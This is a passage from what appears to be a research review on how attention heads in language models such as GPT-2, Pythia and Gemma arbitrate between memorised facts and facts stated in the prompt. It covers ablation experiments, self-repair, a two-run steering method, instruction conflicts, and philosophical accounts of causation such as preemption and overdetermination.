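Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the same experiments and noticed the same flaw. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts concern cars or computers, and nearly all of those are about which company makes a product, such as the "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This also undermines the finding that GPT-2 small stores the fact at the subject's position. A logit lens applied to the first word of "Honda Aviator" may pick up Honda because the word is there. Dotsinski and colleagues found no special role for the subject's position in Pythia-6.9B, and interpreted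 the original results for that model the same way.

Pythia depends less on the hint, which appears in only 29% of its prompts. Campregher and colleagues could still raise the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40% when the hint was absent. They suggest that the models differ because of how the prompts were selected. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that a model completes correctly on its own, and a small model passes that test mostly when the subject reveals the answer.

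That selection was also flawed. Dotsinski and colleagues found that, without the Redefine sentence, the factual token was the model's top prediction on only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts. On nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the model was therefore not overriding a factual answer when it chose the counterfactual token.

The error has little effect on the main result. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again and kept 6,098 for GPT-2 small. The model gave the factual token on 5.0% of them, and on 46% of those it still answered with one of the two tokens after they multiplied the two heads' attention by 5. They also confirmed that attention layers matter more than MLP layers and that a few heads dominate in both models. The original measurements are sound, but their interpretation is disputed.

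### Wording, subject area and model

If heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond to copying, their effect should depend on how strongly a prompt leads the model to copy. Campregher and colleagues reworded the two sentences of each prompt in different patterns without changing the facts. One pattern begins "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and another "Many people know iPhone." The table gives GPT-2 small's share of factual answers for some combinations of patterns, before and after multiplying the two heads' attention.

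| False statement | Sentence to complete | Unmodified | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| Original | "Consider" | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% |
| "Consider" | Original | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |

GPT-2 small almost always copies when the second sentence repeats the pattern of the first, but factual answers become more common when the patterns differ, and their share peaks at a lower level of suppression. The model's knowledge is the same in every row, so the variation must come from how the prompt is written.

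Turning the second sentence into a question weakens copying further. Dotsinski and colleagues followed the false statement with questions such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", using 4,329 that GPT-2 small answers correctly without the false statement. With no intervention, the model gave the factual token on 49.8% of them, about as often as it did with the original wording when the two heads were strengthened.

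They then strengthened the heads on these questions too, multiplying their attention by 5 (they call this ablation, although it amplifies the heads). Counterfactual answers fell by 1,996, but factual answers rose by only 593. The other 1,403 answers matched neither token. The model could answer all of these questions correctly on its own, so if the heads carried the fact, strengthening them should have turned more of the counterfactual answers into factual ones. Dotsinski and colleagues likewise conclude that the heads suppress copying rather than enforce recall.

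Even the opening word affects the share of factual answers. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered it to 1.9%, while "Assess" raised it to 6.4%. Strengthening the two heads raised these shares to 31% and 49%, respectively.

The copying may require only that a word appear in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models assign higher logits to any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a single random word placed before an unrelated question. The probability of such a token often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low level. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so content also matters. Still, some of the support for Google on a Redefine prompt may come from the word's presence alone, and would remain even if the model did not use the instruction to redefine.

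A head's effect also depends on the subject area. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10, factual answers overtook counterfactual ones only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. Campregher and colleagues found that the main heads in GPT-2 small varied in strength with the type of answer, but each consistently favoured either the stated answer or the trained one. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a large effect for one type of answer and almost none for another. Head 24.5 favoured the stated answer when the question was about a place and the trained answer when it was about a language.

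Head 20.18, the strongest opponent of the stated answer in Pythia, mostly affects answers other than organisations, and its weights relate to places and languages. It is therefore more specialised than a head that suppresses any copied token. This specialisation could reflect which words the head can suppress, so it does not by itself show that the head stores facts about them. But it is a reason not to assume that every head on the memory side of a larger model works like 10.7.

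Llama 3.1 8B gave the weakest results. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, 27.20, that clearly favoured the counterfactual token, while support for the factual token was spread over many heads. Switching off 27.20, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the factual token by 5, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that the roles may be less concentrated in this model, or that the logit lens may fail to identify the right heads.

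Self-repair is a third possible explanation for the small effect. Four layers follow the one containing head 27.20, and Rushing and Nanda observed repair after ablating single heads in an older Llama model of similar size. Dotsinski and colleagues did not measure whether later heads took over the copying, so the small effect does not show how much 27.20 normally contributes.

### What remains of the competition account

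Defenders of the competition account can reasonably reply that lowering Google's logit does not by itself produce Apple. GPT-2 small chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and if nothing had raised Apple's logit, suppressing Google would produce some other word. So the trained answer must already be present for suppression to reveal it. On this view, heads 10.7 and 11.10 do not carry the memory, but they help determine whether it reaches the output.

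Research on recall without conflict supports the first part of this reply. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that models complete a prompt such as "plays the sport of" by adding up several contributions. Some heads read the athlete's name and raise the scores of attributes associated with that person. Others read the relation and raise the scores of many sports, as do the MLP layers. The correct sport comes out ahead because both kinds of contribution raise its score, and none of them lowers a rival's.

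The conflict experiments support the same conclusion, because they produced factual answers that copying from the subject cannot explain. After Campregher and colleagues strengthened the suppression, GPT-2 small gave the factual token on 23% of prompts where the subject's name did not contain the answer, and Pythia did so on about 40%.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* reports a larger effect in other models. The researchers averaged each model's internal states separately for prompts with relevant and irrelevant false contexts, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at the position of the stated false answer. Before this change, the models almost never gave the true answer to questions from the PopQA dataset. Afterwards, Gemma2-2B gave it on up to 66% of the questions, T5Gemma-2B on 74%, and the smaller OLMo-2-1B on 25%, so the models had those facts available even before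 the change.

But recall again came from suppressing the stated answer. To restore it, the researchers had to add ten times as much of the vector as they needed to induce copying, and adding it worked only at the stated answer's position. It also made the models' text markedly less fluent.

The test with true statements gives the competition account some further support. Strengthening the two heads by a factor of 5 raised factual answers on the original prompts to about half, so it displaced the false statement very often, but it displaced the true statement much less often. We would expect this difference if recall also supports the true answer, because suppression would then have to overcome both recall and copying. But some of the extra support for the true answer could be copying from the subject's name, since that appears in most of the GPT-2 prompts.

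The reply's second point is also right, since the interventions do change which answer wins. Strengthening heads 10.7 and 11.10 changes the winner, while strengthening random heads in the same layers does not. But to change the winner, the heads only need to affect the gap between the two logits. A component that reduces copying in every context will affect that gap whenever one of the candidates is a copy.

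The experiments therefore support a modest version of the competition account, in which recall raises the logit of one token, copying raises that of another, and the model outputs the token with the higher logit. Any two plausible continuations compete in this sense. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that a memory process in GPT-2 small acts against copying through heads 10.7 and 11.10, because the behavior of those heads depends on what the model is about to copy, whether or not it is true.

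More recent ablations also suggest that the outcome depends more on the heads that copy from the prompt than on the memory heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Suppressing the five strongest context heads cut the share of answers taken from the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing the five strongest memory heads raised it by only 4 to 25 points.

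## Heads that change sides between memory and context

Most work on memory heads and context heads uses questions about capital cities. To find such heads, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B had answered with the memorised capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one. They measured the direct effect of each of the model's 384 heads on the two cities' logits. Several heads consistently favoured either the memorised capital or the false one. They then multiplied these heads' outputs by various factors and kept the two that changed the most answers, memory head 15.7 and a context head in layer 19.

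Reversing the memory head produced the large rise in context answers described earlier. The other interventions did much less when Yu and colleagues applied them to all 62,992 pairings of a country with a false capital. Amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers from 43% to only about 50%. Amplifying the context head raised context answers by 12 percentage points but lowered memorised ones by about 20, so more answers named neither city. Yu and colleagues suggest that recall also depends on the MLP layers, which they did not alter.

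The large effect is also harder to interpret than it looks. Before the intervention, 31% of the answers named neither city, often because the model repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Reversing head 15.7 cut this share to about 10%. On net, then, about 21 of the 60 points gained by context answers came from answers that had named neither city, not from memory answers.

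The number of answers that opened with "The capital of" and the country's name also rose, from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these went on to give the false city. The prompt contains the same sentence, so a model that starts to repeat it will tend to finish it the same way. Yu and colleagues suspect that reversing the head shifts copying from the country to the city, though they did not test this. They also found that reversing a second head, 11.11, had a similar effect, although its weights showed no clear link to geography. On the Counterfact prompts, the same interventions reduced both memorised and context answers and produced more invalid ones, as one would expect if they damaged the model rather than shifted a balance between two sources.

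### Sorting heads and pruning them

Jin and colleagues looked for whole groups of heads. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they scored each head by how sensitive the model's loss was to that head's output:

importance = average of |head output · gradient of the loss|.

A head's memory score is its importance when the target is the trained answer minus its importance when the target is the prompt's answer. Its context score comes from the same kind of subtraction on prompts where the model follows the context. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that strongly lowers an answer's logit can score as high as one that raises it, so Jin and colleagues also checked the outputs of the top 5% of heads on each score. The top token from the memory heads was more often the trained answer, and the top token from the context heads was more often the prompt's answer.

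For their main method, they switched from this gradient score to path patching to choose which heads to prune, because they considered the score too sensitive to the influence of other heads. When they used the score to prune Pythia-12B in favour of context, the share of context answers instead fell from 40.3% to 19.6%, while memorised answers stayed at about 59%. The remaining answers, about a fifth, matched neither.

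Path patching worked much better on average, but its results varied greatly. The table shows four cases in which Jin and colleagues used it to increase context answers. In all four, they had chosen the heads using capital-city prompts.

| Model and question | Context answers | Memorised answers | Neither, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, capitals | 62.5% → 99.3% | 37.5% → 0.2% | 0.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, official languages | 80.3% → 99.9% | 18.8% → 0.1% | 0% |
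| Pythia-6.9B, capitals in a longer document | 25.2% → 30.0% | 74.8% → 34.4% | 35.6% |
| OPT-1.3B, continents | 80.8% → 44.1% | 19.2% → 1.6% | 54.3% |

In the first two rows, the prompt's answer replaces the trained one, as the competition account predicts. In the last two, pruning removes many of the trained answers without replacing them with the prompt's, and in OPT-1.3B it also removes nearly half of the prompt's answers. Either those heads did something that both kinds of answer needed, or removing them disrupted the model more generally. Jin and colleagues say they did not explore how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

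They conclude that the heads are universal, because pruning heads found using questions about capitals also changed answers about languages, countries and continents. The evidence is uneven. In Pythia-6.9B, pruning heads to favour memory raised the share of memorised answers from 53.3% to 90.2% for capitals, but only from 41.3% to 41.8% for questions about which country a city is in.

Another of their experiments shows that the answer alone does not reveal how the model produced it. They gave GPT-2 XL two statements about a country, one naming its true capital and the other a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt showed that the model was mostly copying the true capital from the text and no longer retrieving it from the country's name.

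### The same head on different prompts

Li and colleagues tested whether a head keeps its role when the form of the conflict changes. They asked Gemma-2B for capitals using three kinds of prompt. The clean prompt contained no false statement. The substitution conflict put one false sentence before the question, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing." The coherent conflict used a paragraph that described Beijing as the heart of France and its centre of politics, arts and commerce.

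The researchers zeroed one attention layer, one MLP layer or one whole block at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the trained answer. Removing nearly any of them lowered this probability on clean prompts and raised it on coherent conflicts. Results on substitution conflicts were mixed. In this 26-layer model, only six attention layers and one MLP layer raised the probability on all three kinds of prompt when removed, and no whole block did.

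Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a component's role depends on what earlier layers pass to it. The starting probabilities could explain much of the pattern more simply. Li and colleagues kept only countries whose capitals the model knew, so on clean prompts the probability of the trained answer started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. On coherent conflicts it started near zero (0.03 in a related test) and had little room to fall. Any disturbance that made the model less certain would therefore push the two results in opposite directions. One of the basic checks on an ablation listed in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) is whether the measure has room to move.

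The results for single heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much their removal raised the probability of the prompt's answer on substitution conflicts, then removed the top four on coherent conflicts too. They call these heads "context heads" because removing them favours the context, which is the opposite of how Jin and colleagues use the term. The table gives the change in each answer's probability when one head is removed.

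| Head | Prompt's answer, one false sentence | Prompt's answer, coherent passage | Trained answer, one false sentence | Trained answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing either head 9.3 or head 13.5 shifts the model toward the prompt's answer when the prompt contains one false sentence, but toward the trained answer when it contains a coherent passage. Li and colleagues chose these heads for their large effects on substitution conflicts, so one would expect somewhat smaller effects elsewhere, but not reversals of this size.

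These are total effects, however, and Li and colleagues did not report the heads' direct effects on the two logits. Head 9.3 may directly promote different answers on the two kinds of prompt, perhaps because it attends to different words. Or its output may be much the same each time, but later layers may respond to it differently. In either case, it would be wrong to call 9.3 a memory head or a context head without specifying the prompt, but the head itself switches only in the first case.

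In the results with one false sentence, removing head 8.0 raises the probability of the prompt's answer, the false capital, by 0.18 but lowers that of the trained answer by only 0.03. The other 0.15 comes from tokens that are neither answer, so on these prompts removing the head does not look much like suppressing a memory of the true capital.

Unlike the single sentence, the coherent passage argues for the false capital and also repeats it several times. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the same false sentence twice, with no supporting argument, raised context answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model they tested. A head may therefore change sides because it has more copies of "Beijing" to attend to, rather than because of the passage's argument.

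The large swings that Fouilhé and colleagues produced by changing wording and filler show how much a head's apparent role could depend on the prompt used to measure it, although they did not ablate anything. In Pythia-2.8B, moving the false sentence from before the filler text to after it, right next to the question, also cut context answers from 92.5% to 40.7%. If the model simply copied the most recent statement, context answers should have increased. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 31 models and found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This agrees with the late position of the heads in the earlier studies, though it does not identify the components responsible.

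Heads seem to keep their roles better when the model changes than when the prompt does. Pandere and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions, using an index that runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head:

index = (pull towards context − pull towards memory) ÷ (|pull towards context| + |pull towards memory|).

Only two or three heads in each model family changed sign after the training. Yet when a single false sentence contradicted what the models had memorised, the base models gave the context answer 65–87% of the time and the trained models only 22–37%. A list of memory heads and context heads is therefore not enough to predict which answer a model will give. With a coherent passage, both the base and trained models followed the context at least 88% of the time.

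### When removing more heads stops helping

If several heads each suppress the trained answer, removing all of them should strengthen it more than removing any one. Li and colleagues tested this on coherent conflicts. They ranked heads on a small sample of prompts by how much removing each one alone strengthened the trained answer. They then removed the highest-ranked heads together on the remaining prompts.

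| Heads removed | Probability of the trained answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Changes in probability do not simply add up, so the smaller gain per head when going from one removal to three means little. The fall from 0.24 to 0.14 is more interesting, because removing any one of the ten heads alone helped.

Jin and colleagues' results show a similar peak, though they give it little attention. They gave three models questions along with retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant, and pruned heads that worked against the context. GPT-2 XL answered correctly 45.6% of the time with no pruning, 47.1% with 1% of its heads pruned, 52.2% with 3% and 49.4% with 5%. GPT-J and OPT-2.7B also did best at 3%.

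Self-repair could produce such a peak. As more copying heads are removed, others may take over the copying and bring the false answer back. But ordinary, partial repair would only make each further removal help the trained answer less. For the trained answer to decline, the response to removing the last seven heads must outweigh what those heads had been contributing. That is possible, since Rushing and Nanda observed overcorrection after removing single heads, and a backup might respond only once most of the heads it backs up are gone. Li and colleagues compare their result to the hydra effect, but they did not measure whether any remaining head wrote more of the false answer.

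They favour a different explanation, in which a head that copies in the intact model begins to recall once earlier heads are gone. They illustrate it with a transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head marks every token with the token before it. The second uses those marks to find the token to copy, but it can also attend to the subject of a fact and write the trained answer. The model gives the trained answer if

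e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄,

where C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the token to copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the corresponding answers. Suppose C₁ is 2 and the other three are 1. Copying scores about 7.4 and recall about 2.7, so the model copies. Without the first head, nothing marks the token to copy. C₁ in effect becomes 0, the score for copying falls to 1, and the model recalls the fact. An experimenter who now removes the second head as well, because it looked like a copying head in the intact model, removes the recall too.

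This downstream response to an ablation is not self-repair, because the second head starts to support the other answer instead of restoring what the first one lost. Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, training can produce such a second head. Their proof makes the explanation plausible for Gemma-2B but does not show that it is right.

A third possibility is general damage. Zeroing ten heads may spread probability over many irrelevant tokens, which would make the trained answer less likely even if it still gained on the false one. The table gives only the trained answer's probability, so we can't tell whether the false capital returned or probability shifted to irrelevant tokens. Li and colleagues also did not report removing ten random heads for comparison. Pandere and colleagues did run such a control, on other models and with single false sentences. When they suppressed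 random late-layer heads instead of the same number of context heads, the share of context answers hardly changed. The context heads they identified therefore matter more than random ones, at least when only a few are suppressed.

Such controls may not show that a head is specific to one task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found five heads in a copying task whose removal did more harm than removing random heads or heads from the same layers. The result held on new data, but the heads were not reliably specific to copying. The paper also describes a simple programming error that can invalidate an ablation. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs in a final projection, so zeroing part of the result after that step removes part of every head's output. Effects measured this way had almost no correlation (0.057) with those measured correctly. Jin and colleagues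 zero each head before the projection, and Yu and colleagues scale each head's value vectors, so neither study makes this mistake.

### Running the model twice

To get around the problem of heads that change during an intervention, Li and colleagues developed a method they call Just Run Twice. They first test how scaling each head up or down affects the desired answer on clean, substitution and coherent prompts. They discard any head that hurts on one of the three and keep the best five or ten, depending on the model. Four examples are enough for this step. They then run the intact model and save what the chosen heads write. In a second run on the same prompt, they add a multiple of the saved output to whatever each head writes:

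new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run.

A single-run version uses the head's current output in both places. The two versions differ only if altering the earlier heads has changed that output. Suppose a head originally lowers the trained answer's logit by 2 and β is −1. The table shows the head's contribution to the trained answer under each method, depending on its output after the earlier heads have been altered.

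| Head's own contribution now | After one-run method | After two-run method |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (has gone silent) | 0 | +2 |
| +1 (has changed sides) | 0 | +3 |

In the last row, the one-run method deletes support that the head has just begun to give. The two-run method keeps that support and subtracts the head's original output. Because Li and colleagues fix the saved outputs before they alter anything, no downstream change can affect the size or direction of what they add. The rest of the model can still respond, however, so other heads may compensate. The method can also be a stronger intervention than removing the head, as the second row shows, so its success does not measure how much a head normally contributes.

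It steers models well. When questions on six kinds of fact came with a coherent false passage, Gemma-2B gave the answer it learned in training only 0.2% of the time. The one-run method raised this to 52.7% and the two-run method to 73.4%, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 79%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures with coherent passages were 0.4%, 73.7% and 84.7%. Jin and colleagues' pruning method reached about 40% in both models. However, pruning can only zero a head, while Li and colleagues also tuned how strongly to scale each set of heads.

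The comparison between one and two runs is also relevant to the fall from 0.24 to 0.14. As Li and colleagues combined more heads, only the one-run results became unstable. If altering many heads were harmful in itself, the two-run results should have become unstable too. This is some evidence that the heads' outputs changed during the intervention. It is not conclusive, because a stronger push towards the trained answer could mask the damage, and it does not show whether the changes were self-repair or a switch from copying to recall.

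The method also works in the other direction, on Memo Trap, where the model should follow the prompt instead of completing a familiar text. The table gives the percentage of proverbs that models ended with the requested word. "Reminder" means an added instruction to rely on the prompt and ignore memory, and "pruned" means Jin and colleagues' method.

| Model | Unmodified | Reminder | Pruned | One run | Two runs |
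|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 26.5 | 26.6 | 57.8 | 26.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.6 | 25.7 | 68.7 | 34.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.5 | 23.9 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 75.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.0 | 27.1 | 51.5 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Phi-2 | 32.3 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 32.3 | 33.4 | 42.1 | 32.3 | 64.0 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using examples of this task, so the table shows the method at its best. Memo Trap has three other tasks, which involve hateful statements, the history of science and the translation of proverbs. On these, Gemma-2B averaged 65.5% with the one-run method, 66.0% with the two-run method and 53.2% unmodified. The two-run method scored about nine points higher than the one-run method in Llama 2 and five points higher in Llama 3. Changes during the intervention therefore seem to matter more for some tasks and models than for others.

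### Conflicts between instructions

Of the tasks in these ablation studies, Memo Trap comes closest to testing an explicit instruction. All the others set a stated fact against a remembered one. But the requested word in Memo Trap also appears in the prompt, so a model can succeed just by copying it. A better test of following instructions would require something the model can't copy, such as an answer of fewer than five words.

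Instructions affect which source a model uses. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, followed a false statement in a document nearly every time when told to answer only from that document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show which components respond to the instruction.

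Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt, which is meant to take priority, might ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. For each instruction, Zeng added up the direct contributions that all the attention heads carried from it to the logit of the answer's first word. The two instructions pushed that logit in opposite directions in 25.61% of cases, and the system prompt had the larger influence in only about 11% of those. Competition would produce opposing signals like these, but Zeng measured only direct effects on a single word, without removing anything, and the first word of an answer is a poor indicator of its length.

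Zeng also tried to make the model follow the system prompt more closely by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector shortened answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that it amplifies instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction, but the vector may instead favour short answers, which would also explain the result.

Other studies also choose heads or layers without testing what happens when they are removed. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) compares each head's attention on matched prompts whose instructions either agree or conflict, and selects the layers whose heads change most. A large change shows that a head is sensitive to the conflict, but not that the answer depends on that head.

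*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) goes further by steering heads during conflicts between system and user instructions. Choosing heads by their direct effects worked about as well as choosing them by a gradient that also accounts for later layers. Steering only the heads that the direct-effect score had rejected sometimes gave worse results than no steering, so the score does pick out heads that are useful for control. Downstream responses may still matter here despite the similar results from the two scores, because a gradient taken in the intact model can miss backups, as it did in GPT-2 small.

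Researchers have removed heads in a related case, where the examples in a prompt contradict one another. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives models worked examples, most of which support one rule, and looks for late heads that are too easily swayed by the minority of examples. Direct contributions do not guarantee causal influence, so the researchers then masked different numbers of these heads and measured the change in performance. However, the model has to infer the rule from the examples, and no one has told it which of two instructions to obey. It remains largely untested whether heads that favour a system prompt would still do so after heads that favour the user are removed.

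## What an ablation can show about two processes

Very different arrangements of components can produce the same answer to a conflict prompt, and some of them still look alike after an ablation. Take the prompt about who developed the iPhone. Suppose the model's components add 5 logits to Google, the context answer, and 3 to Apple, the memory answer, so that Google leads by 2. Apple's 3 logits always come from the same other components, but Google's 5 could come about in at least four ways:

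- Lone head: one context head writes all 5 logits, and nothing takes over if an experimenter removes it.
- Backed-up head: one context head writes all 5 logits, but if an experimenter removes it, a later head that had been silent writes 4.
- Suppressed copying: copying heads write 6.25 logits, and a later suppressing head takes away a fifth of whatever they write, here 1.25.
- Switching head: one head writes 5 logits for whichever answer the prompt favours. Here that is Google, but if the prompt began "Ignore the next sentence", it would be Apple.

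| Component removed | Its direct effect on Google | Google afterwards | Apple afterwards | Google's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lone head | 5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Backed-up head | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Suppressing head | −1.25 | 6.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Switching head | 5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The results for the lone head and the switching head are identical, including the direct effect. An experimenter who sees the answer change from Google to Apple cannot tell whether the head always supports the context answer or can support either one. On the "Ignore" prompt, the switching head raises Apple from 3 to 8, so removing it there would make it look like a memory head. Distinguishing the two cases requires a second kind of prompt, and some heads in Gemma-2B reversed their effect when the prompt changed.

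The backed-up head looks unimportant because Google still has the higher score without it, at 4 to 3. Removing a minor head that writes 1 logit alongside others that steadily write 4 would leave the same score. The direct effect distinguishes the two heads in this case, since it is 5 logits for the backed-up head and 1 for the minor one.

Removing the suppressing head widens Google's lead over Apple to 3.25 logits. Removing a memory head that supplied 1.25 of Apple's 3 logits would widen the lead by the same amount, so the suppressing head looks like a memory head, although it carries no memory of who developed the iPhone. The separate logits would differ, at 6.25 for Google and 3 for Apple without the suppressing head, and 5 and 1.75 without the memory head. A study that reports only the lead, or only the share of each answer, cannot distinguish the two cases.

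Suppressed copying can also look like competition between memory and context. Removing the copying heads leaves nothing to suppress, so Google's score falls to 0 and Apple leads by 3. Removing the suppressing head instead increases Google's original lead. The competition account predicts the same opposite effects from removing context heads and memory heads, but the heads removed here deal only with copying.

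### Causes that the outcome did not need

The model would still have answered "Google" without the backed-up head, which might suggest that the head did not cause the answer. Philosophers have studied this kind of case for decades. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. An ablation applies the same test to a component, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers assume this theory without accounting for its known problems.

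The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the main problem with an example in which two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, does not shoot. If she had not fired, the second assassin would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on her shot in Lewis's sense, even though she plainly killed him. Philosophers call this preemption, because her shot prevented a backup from having the same effect. In overdetermination, both bullets strike at once and either would have been enough.

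In both cases the victim would have died anyway, but that doesn't clear the person who fired. Whether the shot killed the dictator depends on what actually happened, not on what would have happened without the shot.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. He adds that ordinary ablation would find the original component and miss its backup, but this is true only when the repair is incomplete. In the iPhone example, ablating the original head reveals it because the answer's support drops from 5 logits to 4. If the backup wrote 5 logits instead, removing either head alone would change nothing. Even an incomplete repair can cause researchers to miss the original head, because they usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5 logits, they would discard this head even though it wrote all of the winning answer's support.

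Lewis's first solution was to look for a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-flight depends on the assassin taking aim. The death depends on the bullet, because by then her partner has already decided not to fire. A transformer has a similar moment, after the backup head has read the residual stream and written nothing to it but before the model computes the logits. Deleting the original head's output from the stream at that point would reduce Google's logit to 0. A direct effect measures this change, so it can identify a head that ordinary ablation misses.

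The chain fails in another standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Even if her rock vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would break the bottle a moment later, so the breakage doesn't depend on any stage of her throw.

McGrath and colleagues raised the same difficulty about the hydra effect. They asked whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that produces it in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, meaning what caused a particular event, might help, but did not apply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halpern, Judea Pearl and others handle preemption in roughly the same way. They write down how each variable depends on the others:

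- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

To test a suspected cause, they change it while holding everything outside its path to the effect at its actual value. Billy's rock missed. If we hold that fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we hold Suzy's hit fixed, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

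The same procedure works for the backed-up head. Write h for what the original head adds to Google and b for what the backup adds:

b = 0 if h = 5, and b = 4 if h = 0

Google = h + b

In the intact model, b is 0. If an experimenter holds b at 0 and removes the original head, the score for Google falls from 5 to 0. If the experimenter holds h at 5 and removes the backup, the score stays at 5. So the original head caused the answer and the backup did not. This answers McGrath and colleagues' question for this simple case, but real backups are less clear-cut. Those in GPT-2 small already gave the right name some support while the name movers were working, so they were minor causes of the answer as well as backups.

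### When both causes act at once

Overdetermination is harder to detect. Suppose two early heads each mark the stated answer, and a later head adds 5 to the logit for Google if it receives at least one mark. Removing one early head changes neither the later head's output nor the final logits. The early heads have no direct effect on the logits, and no other component changes to compensate, so a measurement of self-repair would also be zero.

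Holding the other early head at its actual value doesn't reveal the dependence, because one mark is enough. For such cases, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock relaxes the test by letting the other cause be held at a value it could have had but did not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If Billy had not thrown, the breakage would depend on Suzy's throw. In a model, this means removing one early head and then testing the other.

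The relaxed test, if applied without restriction to the backed-up head, would make the silent backup look like a cause too, because the backup writes 4 logits once the original head is gone. The test would show what the backup can do, even though the backup did nothing to produce this answer. Conditional co-ablation, which finds backups by their importance in a damaged model, has the same limitation.

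Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of components that support the same answer usually add up, so removing one makes at least a measurable difference. But the choice of answer can be overdetermined even when the logits add up normally. If two heads each write 4 logits for Google and Apple has 3, removing either head leaves Google ahead by 1, and removing both lets Apple win. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time and recorded only the answer would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

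When the prompt states the truth, memory and context can overdetermine the answer. In a related puzzle from the encyclopedia, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. Neither order was necessary for them to advance. In a theory published in 2000, Lewis asked what would happen if one order were slightly different. The soldiers would do something else if the major changed his order, but not if the sergeant did.

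A conflict prompt is a similar test, which changes what the text says without changing the model's training. If the answer changes with the text, the text influences it. But this finding is about sources of information, and it is compatible with all four arrangements in the iPhone example. It also doesn't prove that the text was decisive when the text and the training agreed, since the false statement may change how the model processes the prompt.

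Mueller also warns against assuming that influence passes along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. It does not follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, in erasure, an earlier component affects a later one, which affects the output, yet removing the earlier one can leave the output unchanged. So even if a memory head affects a context head, and the context head affects the answer, the memory head may have no effect on the answer.

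### When two kinds of damage have opposite effects

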